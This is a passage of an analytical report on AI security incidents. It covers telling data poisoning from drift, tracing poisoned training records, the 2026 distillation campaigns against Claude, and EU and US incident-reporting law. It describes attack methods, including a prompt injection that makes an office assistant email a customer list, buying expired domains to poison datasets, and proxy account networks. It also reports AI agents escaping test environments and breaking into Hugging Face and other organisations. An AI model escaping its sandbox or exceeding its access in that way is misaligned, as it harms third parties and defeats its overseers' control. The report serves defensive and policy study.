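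Nobody was clearly responsible for making the connection. Several interviewees said that security was a job for the IT department, the web developers or the company's owner. Mink and colleagues recruited them through Upwork, a website for freelancers, and warn against generalising from the results. Freelancers may have less contact with a client's security team than permanent staff do. But the recruitment notice didn't mention security, so the study was unlikely to attract mainly people interested in it.

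Companies can now follow the *GenAI Incident Response guide* (2025) from OWASP, an organisation that publishes free advice on software security. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* describes a team that specialises in AI security incidents. But Greg Touhill, who spoke about the team's work, said that questions about AI security "still greatly outnumber answers".

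There is much less evidence that ordinary companies have caught up. OWASP cites a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which fewer than half of organisations were working to reduce the security risks of generative AI. *Securing AI*, by the consultancy Booz Allen, cites a 2024 survey in which 33.9% of respondents named a lack of AI skills, particularly for flaws like prompt injection, among their biggest gaps. Neither figure measures whether security and machine learning teams now work together.

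Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) address the question more directly in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, but they surveyed only 12 professionals, some of whom they recruited at a conference in 2023. Those with a background in security were more concerned about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning made no statistically significant difference. But the *p*-values for work experience were 0.035 for security and 0.056 for machine learning, just either side of the usual threshold of 0.05. With 12 people, this gap is too small to show that the two groups differ.

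Pustozerova and colleagues list the automatic detection of security incidents in agents as an open research problem. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024) write in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* that nobody yet knows how a company with limited resources should monitor its AI systems to catch as many attacks as possible.

### Harmless failures that look like attacks

People can also mistake an ordinary failure for an attack. IC3's *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency, the FBI and other agencies, gives the rule of thumb that gradual changes in a model's performance suggest drift, while abrupt and dramatic ones suggest an attack. But the same guidance lists a switch from miles to kilometres in a data feed as a possible cause of drift. A model that expects miles would go wrong as soon as the switch happened, so a company that followed the rule would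 suspect an attack. The rule also fails when an attacker poisons the data gradually over several months.

In another example from IC3, two companies merge and employees begin to open files they had never used before. An AI system that looks for intruders might treat this as a threat. Natural trojans can mislead backdoor scanners in the same way.

Missed attacks and false alarms can cancel out in the total number of attacks reported. Suppose companies investigate 1,000 model failures, of which 20 are attacks. If they recognise half of the attacks and wrongly blame an attacker for 1% of the 980 ordinary failures, they would report 10 real attacks and about 10 false ones. The total would be about right, but half of the real attacks would be missing and about half of the reports would be wrong.

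### A fraud model that gets worse after retraining

Suppose a bank retrains its fraud model every month on the past year's payments. The labels come from customer complaints and an outside firm that reviews suspicious payments. After the June retraining, the share of fraud that the model catches falls from 90% to 80%.

Drift could explain this if customers had moved to a new instant payment service and fraudsters had followed them. The cause could also be a pipeline fault, an error in the software that collects and prepares the data. For example, a supplier may have begun to send amounts in cents instead of euros, or the bank may have retrained the model before the latest complaints arrived, so that recent frauds were labelled as legitimate. A third possibility is a poisoning attack. Criminals might have spent months making harmless payments with an unusual pattern to teach the model that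 the pattern is safe, or someone at the outside firm might have deliberately labelled real frauds as legitimate.

The speed of the fall doesn't help here. The new model replaces the old one all at once, so poison that built up over three months would take effect in a single day. The bank has to run more specific checks:

1. Test the old and new models on the same recent payments, with labels that the bank's own investigators have confirmed. If both models do badly, the payments have changed or the live data feed is faulty. If only the new one does, the problem probably lies in the retraining.
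2. Retrain with last month's data and this month's code, then the other way round. This shows whether the data or the code is to blame.
3. Compare the two months' data field by field, looking for changed units, missing values, duplicates and late labels. A pipeline fault often affects a whole field or every record from one source.
4. Compare the stored data with the checksums and provenance records from when it arrived, to see whether it has changed since.
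5. Ask investigators to relabel a sample of payments without seeing the original labels, then check whether the errors come mainly from a few accounts, shops or reviewers.
6. Remove the suspicious records and retrain. If the model recovers, those records probably caused the fall.
7. Examine the frauds that only the new model misses. If they share an unusual feature that criminals began to use soon after the retraining, poisoning becomes more likely.

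The bank can run the first four checks only if it has kept the old model, data, code and checksums. The seventh check is less useful than it seems, because criminals may happen to find a weakness that nobody planted.

Suppose that 70% of such falls are due to drift, 28% to pipeline faults and 2% to poisoning. After each check, the bank multiplies the probability of each explanation by the chance of seeing that result if the explanation were true, then rescales the three products to add up to 100%. The starting figures and the chances below are assumptions, and the calculation treats the checks as independent. Each cell lists drift, pipeline fault and poisoning in that order.

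| Result | Chance of this result under each explanation | Probability of each explanation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Before any checks | – | 70%, 28%, 2% |
| Only the new model does badly | 10%, 80%, 90% | 22%, 72%, 6% |
| No fault found in the code, units or timing | 95%, 15%, 90% | 57%, 29%, 14% |
| Wrong labels come mainly from a few sources | 2%, 20%, 60% | 7%, 38%, 55% |

After the first check, a pipeline fault is about 12 times as likely as poisoning. An engineer who then restores the old model and logs a failed retraining has made a sensible guess, and the bank's customers are safe again. But if the cause was poisoning, the bank has logged an attack as an ordinary failure, and the poisoned records are still in the data for the next retraining.

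Even if the bank continues and all three results favour poisoning over a pipeline fault, the probability of poisoning is only 55%. That probability would rise if the bank found that most of the wrong labels came from one reviewer at the outside firm. But a reviewer who misunderstood the instructions could produce the same labels as one who took a bribe, so to tell them apart the bank would need evidence from outside the model, such as messages, payments or login records.

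## Tracing an attack to its source

If the bank concludes that someone poisoned its fraud model, it still has to find out which records corrupted the model, how they got into the training data and who put them there. It may answer one of these questions but not the others. For example, the bad labels might all carry one reviewer's name even though someone else used that reviewer's login. For attacks that arrive as queries, the investigator needs to know which input caused the behaviour, how it reached the model and who sent it.

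### Finding the input or the training record

An investigator who has the full context can replay a prompt injection. Suppose the office assistant read 40 documents before it emailed the customer list to a stranger. The investigator can repeat the request with one document left out each time and see which omission stops the email. Language models choose their words partly at random, so one run without the email proves little. An injection that works one time in ten has just under a 5% chance of failing 29 times in a row, so keeping that chance below 5% takes 29 runs per document, or 1,160 runs for all 40. This is affordable if the company kept the necessary records.

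Training data is harder to test by removing parts of it. If a model has a million training records and takes an hour to retrain, retraining it without each record in turn would take 114 years. Those runs might also reveal nothing. If 250 poisoned documents plant a backdoor, it will probably survive the removal of any one of them, so the investigator has to find the poisoned documents as a group.

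Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) offered an early way to do this in *Poison Forensics*. Their method starts from one known wrong answer and the input that produced it, then works by elimination:

1. Describe each training record by the change it would make to the model's weights, and group records with similar effects into clusters.
2. Adjust the model so that it behaves roughly as if it had never seen one of the clusters.
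3. If the model still gives the wrong answer as readily as before, discard that cluster as innocent.
4. Divide the remaining records into new clusters, and repeat until removing any more would weaken the attack.

In tests on image and malware classifiers with six kinds of poisoning, the method found nearly 97% or more of the poisoned records, and more than 98% of the records it flagged were poisoned.

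Newer methods usually score records directly. Let ℓ(*z*) be the model's error on a training record *z*. A training step on *z* moves the weights by −η∇ℓ(*z*), where η is the learning rate. To a first approximation, this changes the error on another example *x* by

−η ∇ℓ(*z*) · ∇ℓ(*x*).

If *x* is the suspicious input paired with the answer the attacker wanted, a large positive product ∇ℓ(*z*) · ∇ℓ(*x*) means that the training example *z* pushed the model towards that answer. *UTrace* (2024) combines such scores for each contributor when several organisations train a model together without sharing their data. It can therefore point to the organisation that supplied the poisoned data, but not to the person responsible, whether someone inside the organisation or an intruder who tampered with its data.

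Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) scaled up such scores in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searching all 160 billion tokens of an 8-billion-parameter model's training text. The passages that most influenced an answer often did not state the relevant fact. An ordinary keyword search found passages that did more reliably. OLMoTrace, a tool that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, finds only word-for-word matches between a model's answer and its training data. It could locate the source of a trigger that the model repeats verbatim, but not the source of a behavior learned from differently worded examples.

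All these methods need both the training data and an example of the bad behaviour. Ranking records by influence will also always put some at the top, even if the model simply made a mistake. Those records may be innocent photographs of cows on grass, so the investigator needs other evidence that someone planted them.

### What the trail leaves out

If the trace ends at a web page, the developer's provenance record may show the page's address and the download date, but not who controlled the page on that date. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*, pointed out that public datasets often list the addresses of pictures rather than containing the pictures themselves. An attacker can buy a listed domain after it expires and replace the pictures without changing the addresses in the list. They estimated that $60 would have bought control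 of 0.01% of either of two large datasets.

Queries to a model can also pass through other hands, and each kind of intermediary hides something different.

| Route | What the developer or provider can see | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Scraped web page | Address, text and date of download | Who wrote or changed the page |
| Anonymous upload of data or a model | File, time and account name | The person behind the account |
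| Proxy service | The proxy's accounts, payment cards and network addresses | The customer who sent the request |
| Stolen API key | The name of the key's rightful owner | The thief |
| Company that forwards its own users' requests | Ordinary questions from real people | What the company does with the answers |
| Transcripts bought from a reseller | The original user's conversation | The buyer, who never contacted the provider |

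Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, describes a large market in resold access to American models, which Anthropic and others don't offer in China. Dealers register accounts in bulk, supply foreign telephone numbers and forge identity documents. Some travel to poor countries to recruit people who will pass identity checks in person. Proxies known as "transfer stations" then forward customers' requests, often at 70% to 90% below the official price. Prices are low partly because some transfer stations also sell conversation logs to companies that train models. Many customers are students, programmers and hobbyists, so a provider that recognises a transfer station's accounts still doesn't know whether they are being used for an extraction attack or for ordinary tasks such as homework.

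### The campaigns of February 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract the abilities of its Claude models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges, or fewer than 700 per account on average. A programmer who used Claude for work could easily reach that number.

The pattern across accounts revealed the campaigns, because queries that look ordinary alone can be strong evidence once someone links them. In Anthropic's example, a prompt told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its full reasoning, and variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The DeepSeek accounts also shared payment methods and synchronized their traffic.

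Linking the accounts shows that someone coordinated them. To identify that person or group, Anthropic relied on matching network addresses, request metadata (information sent with a query, such as its time and the software that sent it), signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors.

| Company | Exchanges | Specific evidence for the name |
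|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Metadata led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Metadata and infrastructure; timing matched the company's public product plans |

The strength of the metadata as evidence depends on what it contained, which Anthropic didn't disclose. A connection from inside a rival's network is much harder to fake than a rival's name typed into a form. The match with MiniMax's product plans is weak evidence by itself, since the plans were public and AI companies release models often. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the MiniMax campaign, nearly half the traffic moved to it within 24 hours, which suggests that a single party controlled the traffic but doesn't identify that party. Anthropic attributed about four-fifths of all the exchanges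 to MiniMax, the case in which it reported no link to named staff.

Anthropic wrote that it was publishing to "make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome". But the post only describes the evidence and includes no logs, network addresses or account records. There are good reasons to withhold these, since publishing them could expose innocent customers and help attackers avoid detection. Anthropic did share technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities, who could check part of the case. The public could not check that the accounts belonged together, that the named companies controlled them or that anyone trained a model on the answers. Latent Space, a newsletter about AI engineering, observes that it is hard to tell from API traffic whether someone intends to train a model on the answers.

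### Replies and objections

Lv and Zhang reported the accusations the next day in *Chinese AI Startups MiniMax, DeepSeek, Moonshot Face Distillation Accusations*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, and received no reply from any of the three companies. In the United States, much of the early criticism accused Anthropic of hypocrisy. Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* that Anthropic had itself paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. Anthropic's own conduct is relevant to how much sympathy it deserves, but not to whether the campaigns took place.

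A more direct reply came in July, after a White House adviser accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to build its new model, Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, who joked that the company must have trained K3 in 15 days, because Fable went public on 1 July and K3 followed on 15 July. The gap was probably longer. According to Uren, Anthropic announced on 30 June that it would restore customers' access to Fable after the US government lifted export controls, so some customers had used it earlier. Developers can also add new data late in training. The short gap makes it very unlikely that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable's answers, but Moonshot could still have used some.

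The Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) also cited the short interval. The ministry said that the accusations lacked evidence and legal backing, and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The last point is about a double standard and does not contradict the accusations.

### From three companies to seven

In June, Anthropic told US lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, raised the figure for Alibaba to over 151 million between May and July and named seven companies in all. It also counted 12.1 million exchanges by DeepSeek in 14 days. At that rate, DeepSeek would have passed its February total in just over four hours. DeepSeek may have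 greatly expanded its campaign, or Anthropic may have become better at tracing it.

The September report also shows why network addresses are poor evidence of who sent a request. After Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic moved to a second pool of accounts, some of which also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An address or payment card could identify the pool, but not the customer who sent a given query.

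According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and kept exchanges for training. Over ten days, Moonshot spread almost 300,000 requests across 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six per account per day. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, so those exchanges left no traffic from SenseTime to trace. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers buying transcripts much harder to stop than direct attacks. But SenseTime reportedly also used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor training runs. If so, its staff described the purpose of the data in Anthropic's own logs, which is better evidence of training than any pattern in the traffic.

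MiniMax had used a shell company to set up a proxy service that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic infers that the service's purpose was to collect training data. That may be right, but a reseller could also choose those models because Chinese customers can't buy them directly.

Two days before that report, the NSA, CISA and FBI published joint guidance on the same subject, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), in the form of an advisory. The agencies named six companies, five of which were also in Anthropic's report, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of their actions. The advisory adds to Anthropic's account because it covers models from several American companies, but the agencies may have relied partly on information from those companies.

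Some of the advisory's details also look wrong. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after DeepSeek first released R1. DeepSeek might have used them for later versions, but not in the period stated. The agencies also say that Moonshot took significant data from Fable 5 for K3, whereas most of the forwarded requests in Anthropic's ten-day example went to its Opus models. These discrepancies are a reason not to treat the advisory as independent proof of each accusation, though they don't clear either company.

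### Is a breach of terms an attack?

Part of the dispute is about the word "attack". Lambert (2026) argues in *The Distillation Panic* that the term "distillation attacks" confuses a standard training technique with abuse of an API, such as jailbreaking or using a false identity. Experts quoted by Shen objected to calling distillation theft, arguing that a model's output isn't under copyright. Anthropic agrees that distillation is often legitimate and defines the illicit kind by its scale, secrecy and lack of authorisation.

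Under the ISO definition, unauthorised use of an asset is an attack. Using a model through a fake identity or a stolen API key therefore qualifies, regardless of copyright law. The case is less clear when a company pays for access under its own name and then trains a rival model on the answers. It has permission to use the model but breaks a condition of that permission, and if this counted as an attack, each provider could change what counts by rewriting its contract. Buying old transcripts is even further from the usual meaning of an attack, because the buyer never accesses the provider's systems. The number of extraction attacks could change a great deal depending on which of these cases are included.

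### Does weak attribution reduce reporting?

Notification laws generally don't require a company to name its attacker. The EU's data protection law, for example, requires a company to describe the nature of a breach, its likely consequences and the company's response. Failing to identify the attacker can therefore reduce reporting only indirectly, by leaving a company unsure that an attack happened, by giving the police nobody to pursue or by making the company less willing to publish.

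Tracing an attack probably matters most because it affects how confident a company can be that an attack happened. If a bank can't find the poisoned records, it will probably record a failed retraining. Finding them may be enough to confirm an attack, even if the culprit remains unknown. With extraction, the sender's identity can matter more. Heavy traffic from a transfer station could come from hundreds of students, but a link to a competitor's researchers is a strong reason to suspect extraction.

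A company can report a crime without knowing who committed it, but a trial needs a defendant and makes public much that the victim would rather keep private. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* concerns an engineer who is appealing a conviction for stealing Google's AI secrets. The engineer was a known insider and the case did not involve an attack on a model. Prosecutors would find it much harder to bring a case against someone who copied a model through a proxy.

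An attack can become public even when the culprit is uncertain. In 2025 an intrusion stopped Jaguar Land Rover's production from September until mid-October. A group calling itself Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters claimed responsibility, but, as Uren recounts, The New York Times reported in mid-2026 that Russian hackers had done it. The attack was public knowledge all along, but its target wasn't a model, and a carmaker can't hide idle factories. Model extraction doesn't halt production, so the victim can choose whether to disclose it.

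The distillation disclosures fit the idea that companies are more willing to publish an attack when they can attribute it. In September Anthropic described campaigns that it had attributed with high confidence to particular companies, but it didn't say how many campaigns it had detected and couldn't attribute. Anthropic also had commercial and political reasons to publish, so it's impossible to tell from these cases how much attribution affected the decision.

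Companies might publish roughly twice as many reports if they could identify the sender of every attack they recognise. Suppose they now identify the sender in 20% of these attacks, and publish 30% of those but only 10% of the rest. They would then publish 14% overall, compared with 30% if they identified every sender and continued to publish at the higher rate. The real increase would be smaller if companies already try hardest to identify the sender in large attacks, which they might have published anyway.

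## What the law requires companies to report

The law sometimes requires a company that has recognised an attack on its model to report it. But legislators wrote most of the relevant rules with accidents, data leaks or investors in mind, so the duty usually depends on the consequences of the attack. If an attacker copies a model or plants a backdoor in it and nothing else happens, few of these rules require a report.

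As of July 2025, only China and the EU required companies to report incidents with general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many different tasks. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws. The table gives the main rules in the EU and the United States.

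| Law or code | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Listed harms | 15 days, with shorter limits for the gravest cases | National authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 55(1)(c) | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Listed harms | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office |
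| EU Code of Practice | Providers that signed it | Listed harms and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days | The EU's AI Office |
| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | Organisations in charge of personal data | Breach of personal data | 72 hours | Data protection authority, and the people affected if the risk to them is high |
| US securities rule | Companies with publicly traded shares | Material cybersecurity incident | Four business days | The public |
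| California, SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | Mostly harms | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State authorities |
| New York, RAISE Act, and Illinois, SB 315 | Developers of the most powerful models | Much as in California | 72 hours, from 2027 | State authorities |

Only the securities rule makes every report public.

### Harm

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

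- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, and that companies have complained about this. But the definition of a serious incident doesn't mention attacks, so it covers a software bug that injures a patient but not a backdoor that nobody has used.

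Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they occurred. A provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The report is due at most 15 days after the provider or the organisation using the system learns of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or an infringement that affects people in several countries. A provider that doesn't yet have all the facts can send an incomplete report and finish it later.

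These time limits run from when the company learns of the incident, whether or not it suspects an attack. Under the European Commission's draft guidance, as summarised by the law firm Hunton, malfunctions include misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy. A company whose poisoned model has injured someone therefore can't wait to rule out drift and faulty code before reporting. But the report may describe only a fall in accuracy, and the authorities may never learn that an attack caused it.

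Article 73 also helps preserve evidence. The provider must investigate, and it must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. A company that retrained a suspect model and deleted the old one without first telling the authorities would break this rule.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the simplified procedures for small companies leave their reporting duties under Article 73 intact. However, for medical devices, and for some other systems whose providers already have equivalent reporting duties under EU law, Article 73 requires providers to report only breaches of fundamental rights.

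National authorities must pass each report to the Commission, but Article 73 doesn't require anyone to publish it. Under the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), companies that build a high-risk system on their own general-purpose model now usually report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. The AI Office must publish its decisions against these companies, including their names and any penalties. The public may therefore learn of an incident that leads to such a decision, though possibly years later.

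It's unclear whether anyone has a duty to report under Article 73 yet. As Pustozerova and colleagues point out, the article has applied since 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028. The postponed part includes Article 6, which determines whether a system is high-risk. A provider could argue that no system is legally high-risk until those dates, so there is nothing to report. A regulator could answer that legislators could have postponed Article 73 too but did not.

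Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to track and document serious incidents, and to report them to the AI Office with possible remedies. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. It doesn't set a number of days for reporting, and the European Commission's (2025) guidance on Article 73 doesn't cover Article 55. The Commission has since published a separate reporting template for these models, which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes.

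The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the office can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and in serious cases ask the provider to withdraw a model from the market.

### Loss of personal data

Under the GDPR, the organisation in charge of personal data must report a breach to the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, even if no one has been harmed. A breach is a security failure that leads to the loss, destruction, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. The organisation need not report a breach that is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk, but it must still keep an internal record of it. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected.

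Some attacks on models clearly fall under this rule. If an injected instruction makes an AI office assistant email a customer list to a stranger, the company has disclosed personal data. Membership inference against a hospital's model can reveal a patient's diagnosis, so a hospital that noticed it would probably have to report it. Model extraction usually falls outside the rule. A rival that copies a model's programming ability, for example, learns nothing about any individual.

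The theft of weights is harder to classify. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Whether it counts as anonymous depends on how likely it is that someone could extract the data. A company whose model can recite real people's addresses would therefore struggle to argue that someone who stole the weights has no personal data.

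Whether a company must report a poisoning attack depends on how the attacker did it. Changing the diagnosis in a real patient's file alters personal data, but adding a thousand invented patients does not, even though both could damage a model equally.

All 50 US states require companies to notify people when certain kinds of personal information leak (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). The details differ by state. Federal law adds duties for some industries, including healthcare and finance, but has no general rule. These laws apply to AI companies as to any others.

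A company in Europe may have to report the same event to several authorities. Linklaters' *EU Digital Omnibus* describes a European Commission proposal to create a single entry point for reporting incidents and cyberattacks. This would save companies some paperwork but would not by itself require them to report more kinds of attack.

### Financial materiality

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident if it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The SEC's definition of an incident covers any unauthorised event on a company's information systems that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the systems or the information on them. Stealing a model's weights or poisoning its training data can meet this definition even if nobody is hurt.

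The company must file its report within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. It must make that decision without unreasonable delay, but an investigation can take weeks. The US Attorney General can also postpone the disclosure if it would endanger national security or public safety.

The same attack may be material for one company and not for another. Suppose that criminals poison a fraud model and steal $5 million before anyone notices. A bank with an annual profit of $10 billion would lose 0.05% of it and probably wouldn't have to disclose the attack. A lender with an annual profit of $20 million would lose a quarter of it. Damage to a company's reputation can also make an incident material, but large companies can absorb many attacks that investors would never need to know about. The rule doesn't apply to privately held companies.

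The disclosure has to describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the business, but the company may leave out technical details that would hamper its response. It might therefore report that an intruder obtained "proprietary information" without saying that this was a model. Someone compiling a list of attacks on models could read the filing and not know to include the incident.

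### Compromise of the model itself

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI contains the clearest duty to report stolen weights. The Code is a voluntary document that providers can sign to show how they comply with the AI Act. Commitment 9 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets these deadlines for a first report to the AI Office:

| Event | Days after the provider learns that its model was involved |
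|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 |
| Death | 10 |
| Other listed harms | 15 |

The provider must report even if it only suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model was involved. The Code's definition of weight theft includes an unauthorised person gaining access to the weights in their secure storage, even without copying them, and a model copying itself.

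Providers must also investigate the cause and describe the inputs that led to the incident and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. They must send updates on an unresolved case at least every four weeks, send a final report within 60 days of resolving it, and keep the documents for at least five years. These reports cover much of what an outside researcher would want to know about an attack, but they go to regulators, and the Code doesn't require providers to publish them.

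The Code also refers to "near misses", which the AI Act itself never mentions. A near miss is a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Providers don't have to report near misses separately, but they include data on them in a serious incident report if the two appear to be connected. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that the Code also uses near misses elsewhere, for example as a reason for a provider to reassess its whole safety framework.

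California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also mentions model weights, but in a way that excludes most thefts. It covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, and defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, if it results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage
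- loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Because of the condition at the end of the first item, a developer has to report a theft or unauthorised change of its weights only after someone has died or been injured as a result. Suppose a thief copies a model in March, and in November criminals use the copy to sabotage a water plant and people fall ill. The developer would not have to report the theft until November at the earliest. Even then, it would have to know that the criminals had used its model, and it has no logs from a copy that runs on someone else's machines.

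Developers must send their reports to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering the incident. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law exempts these reports from public records requests. From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary with anonymised, combined information. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

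New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027. Fischer and Presta (2026) explain in *AI Goes Off Script* that both cut the time limit to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition as California. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a wider definition. It counted the theft of a model's weights as a safety incident if the theft gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law.

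Merken and Scarcella reported in September 2026 that Congress was considering a bill that would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour by their models, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Another proposal, in the Senate, would let the commerce secretary demand evidence that companies were taking precautions. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly required companies to report when their agents broke out of test environments. The reporting bill, as Merken and Scarcella describe it, covers only what models do, so a company whose model behaved normally after a theft might have nothing to report.

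### What the Hugging Face incident showed about "serious"

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were the attackers, so this was not an attack on a model, but OpenAI reported it to the AI Office. Lawyers have since disagreed about whether OpenAI had to. The answer also matters for stolen weights, because both cases involve a security breach without an obvious harm from the list.

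Fischer and Presta argue that the break-in may not count as a "serious incident" under Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act, since it didn't injure anyone, bring down critical infrastructure, infringe fundamental rights or seriously harm property. The Commission's guidelines do count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidelines aren't binding. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

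OpenAI had signed the Code of Practice, which names cyberattacks among the breaches that providers must report within five days. But the Code's glossary gives precedence to the AI Act's definitions, including that of "serious incident", so a provider could claim that the five-day limit applies only to breaches that also cause a harm listed in that definition. On that reading, the Code's mention of stolen weights would have almost no effect, which can't be what its drafters intended. The AI Office would probably expect a report, but a provider that refused to send one could argue in court that the Code didn't require it.

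Companies may already be interpreting the duty narrowly. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported on 18 September that OpenAI had filed no report on an incident in May in which its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers had made the incident public. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws.

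Outsiders can't always tell whether a company has reported an incident, because there is no public register of reports to check. In another case, OpenAI's agents had turned a German-language website into a discussion forum. Hennis wrote that OpenAI had filed a report about it, and Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not. Euractiv is more likely to be right, because it is a news outlet that covers the Commission directly, while Hennis writes for a training company.

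The AI Office responded with formal requests for information. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI and Anthropic, some of whose models had broken into three outside organisations, had both voluntarily handed over documents that the AI Office found insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the first requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models, but she didn't name the companies. The original story, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), raised the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing.

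Lawyers doubt that the Act requires companies to report incidents that happen before a model's release, because it exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market. But the Code asks providers to report incidents from the model's entire life. This difference could matter a great deal for attacks on models, because a company's newest model may be its most valuable. If someone steals the weights a month before release, the company could argue that the Act doesn't apply yet.

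### Three cases under every rule

The following cases are invented. None of the companies knows who attacked it, but notification laws generally don't require companies to identify the attacker.

In the first case, a leading AI company scans a model it released in Europe and the United States three months ago and finds a backdoor, which someone planted by publishing poisoned web pages. The company confirms from complete logs that nobody ever used the trigger, and it replaces the model.

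In the second case, an intruder uses an engineer's login to copy the weights of a similar company's released model. The company finds the transfer in its network logs. Nobody has been hurt, and the copy has not turned up anywhere.

In the third, someone tampers with the patient records that a European manufacturer uses to update a model for finding tumours in hospital scans. The new version misses more tumours, and one patient suffers serious harm because of a late diagnosis. The table assumes that all the rules are in force, including those due in 2027 and 2028.

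| Rule | Unused backdoor | Copied weights | Poisoned hospital model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | No listed harm | No listed harm | Not for harm to health, since the model is a medical device |
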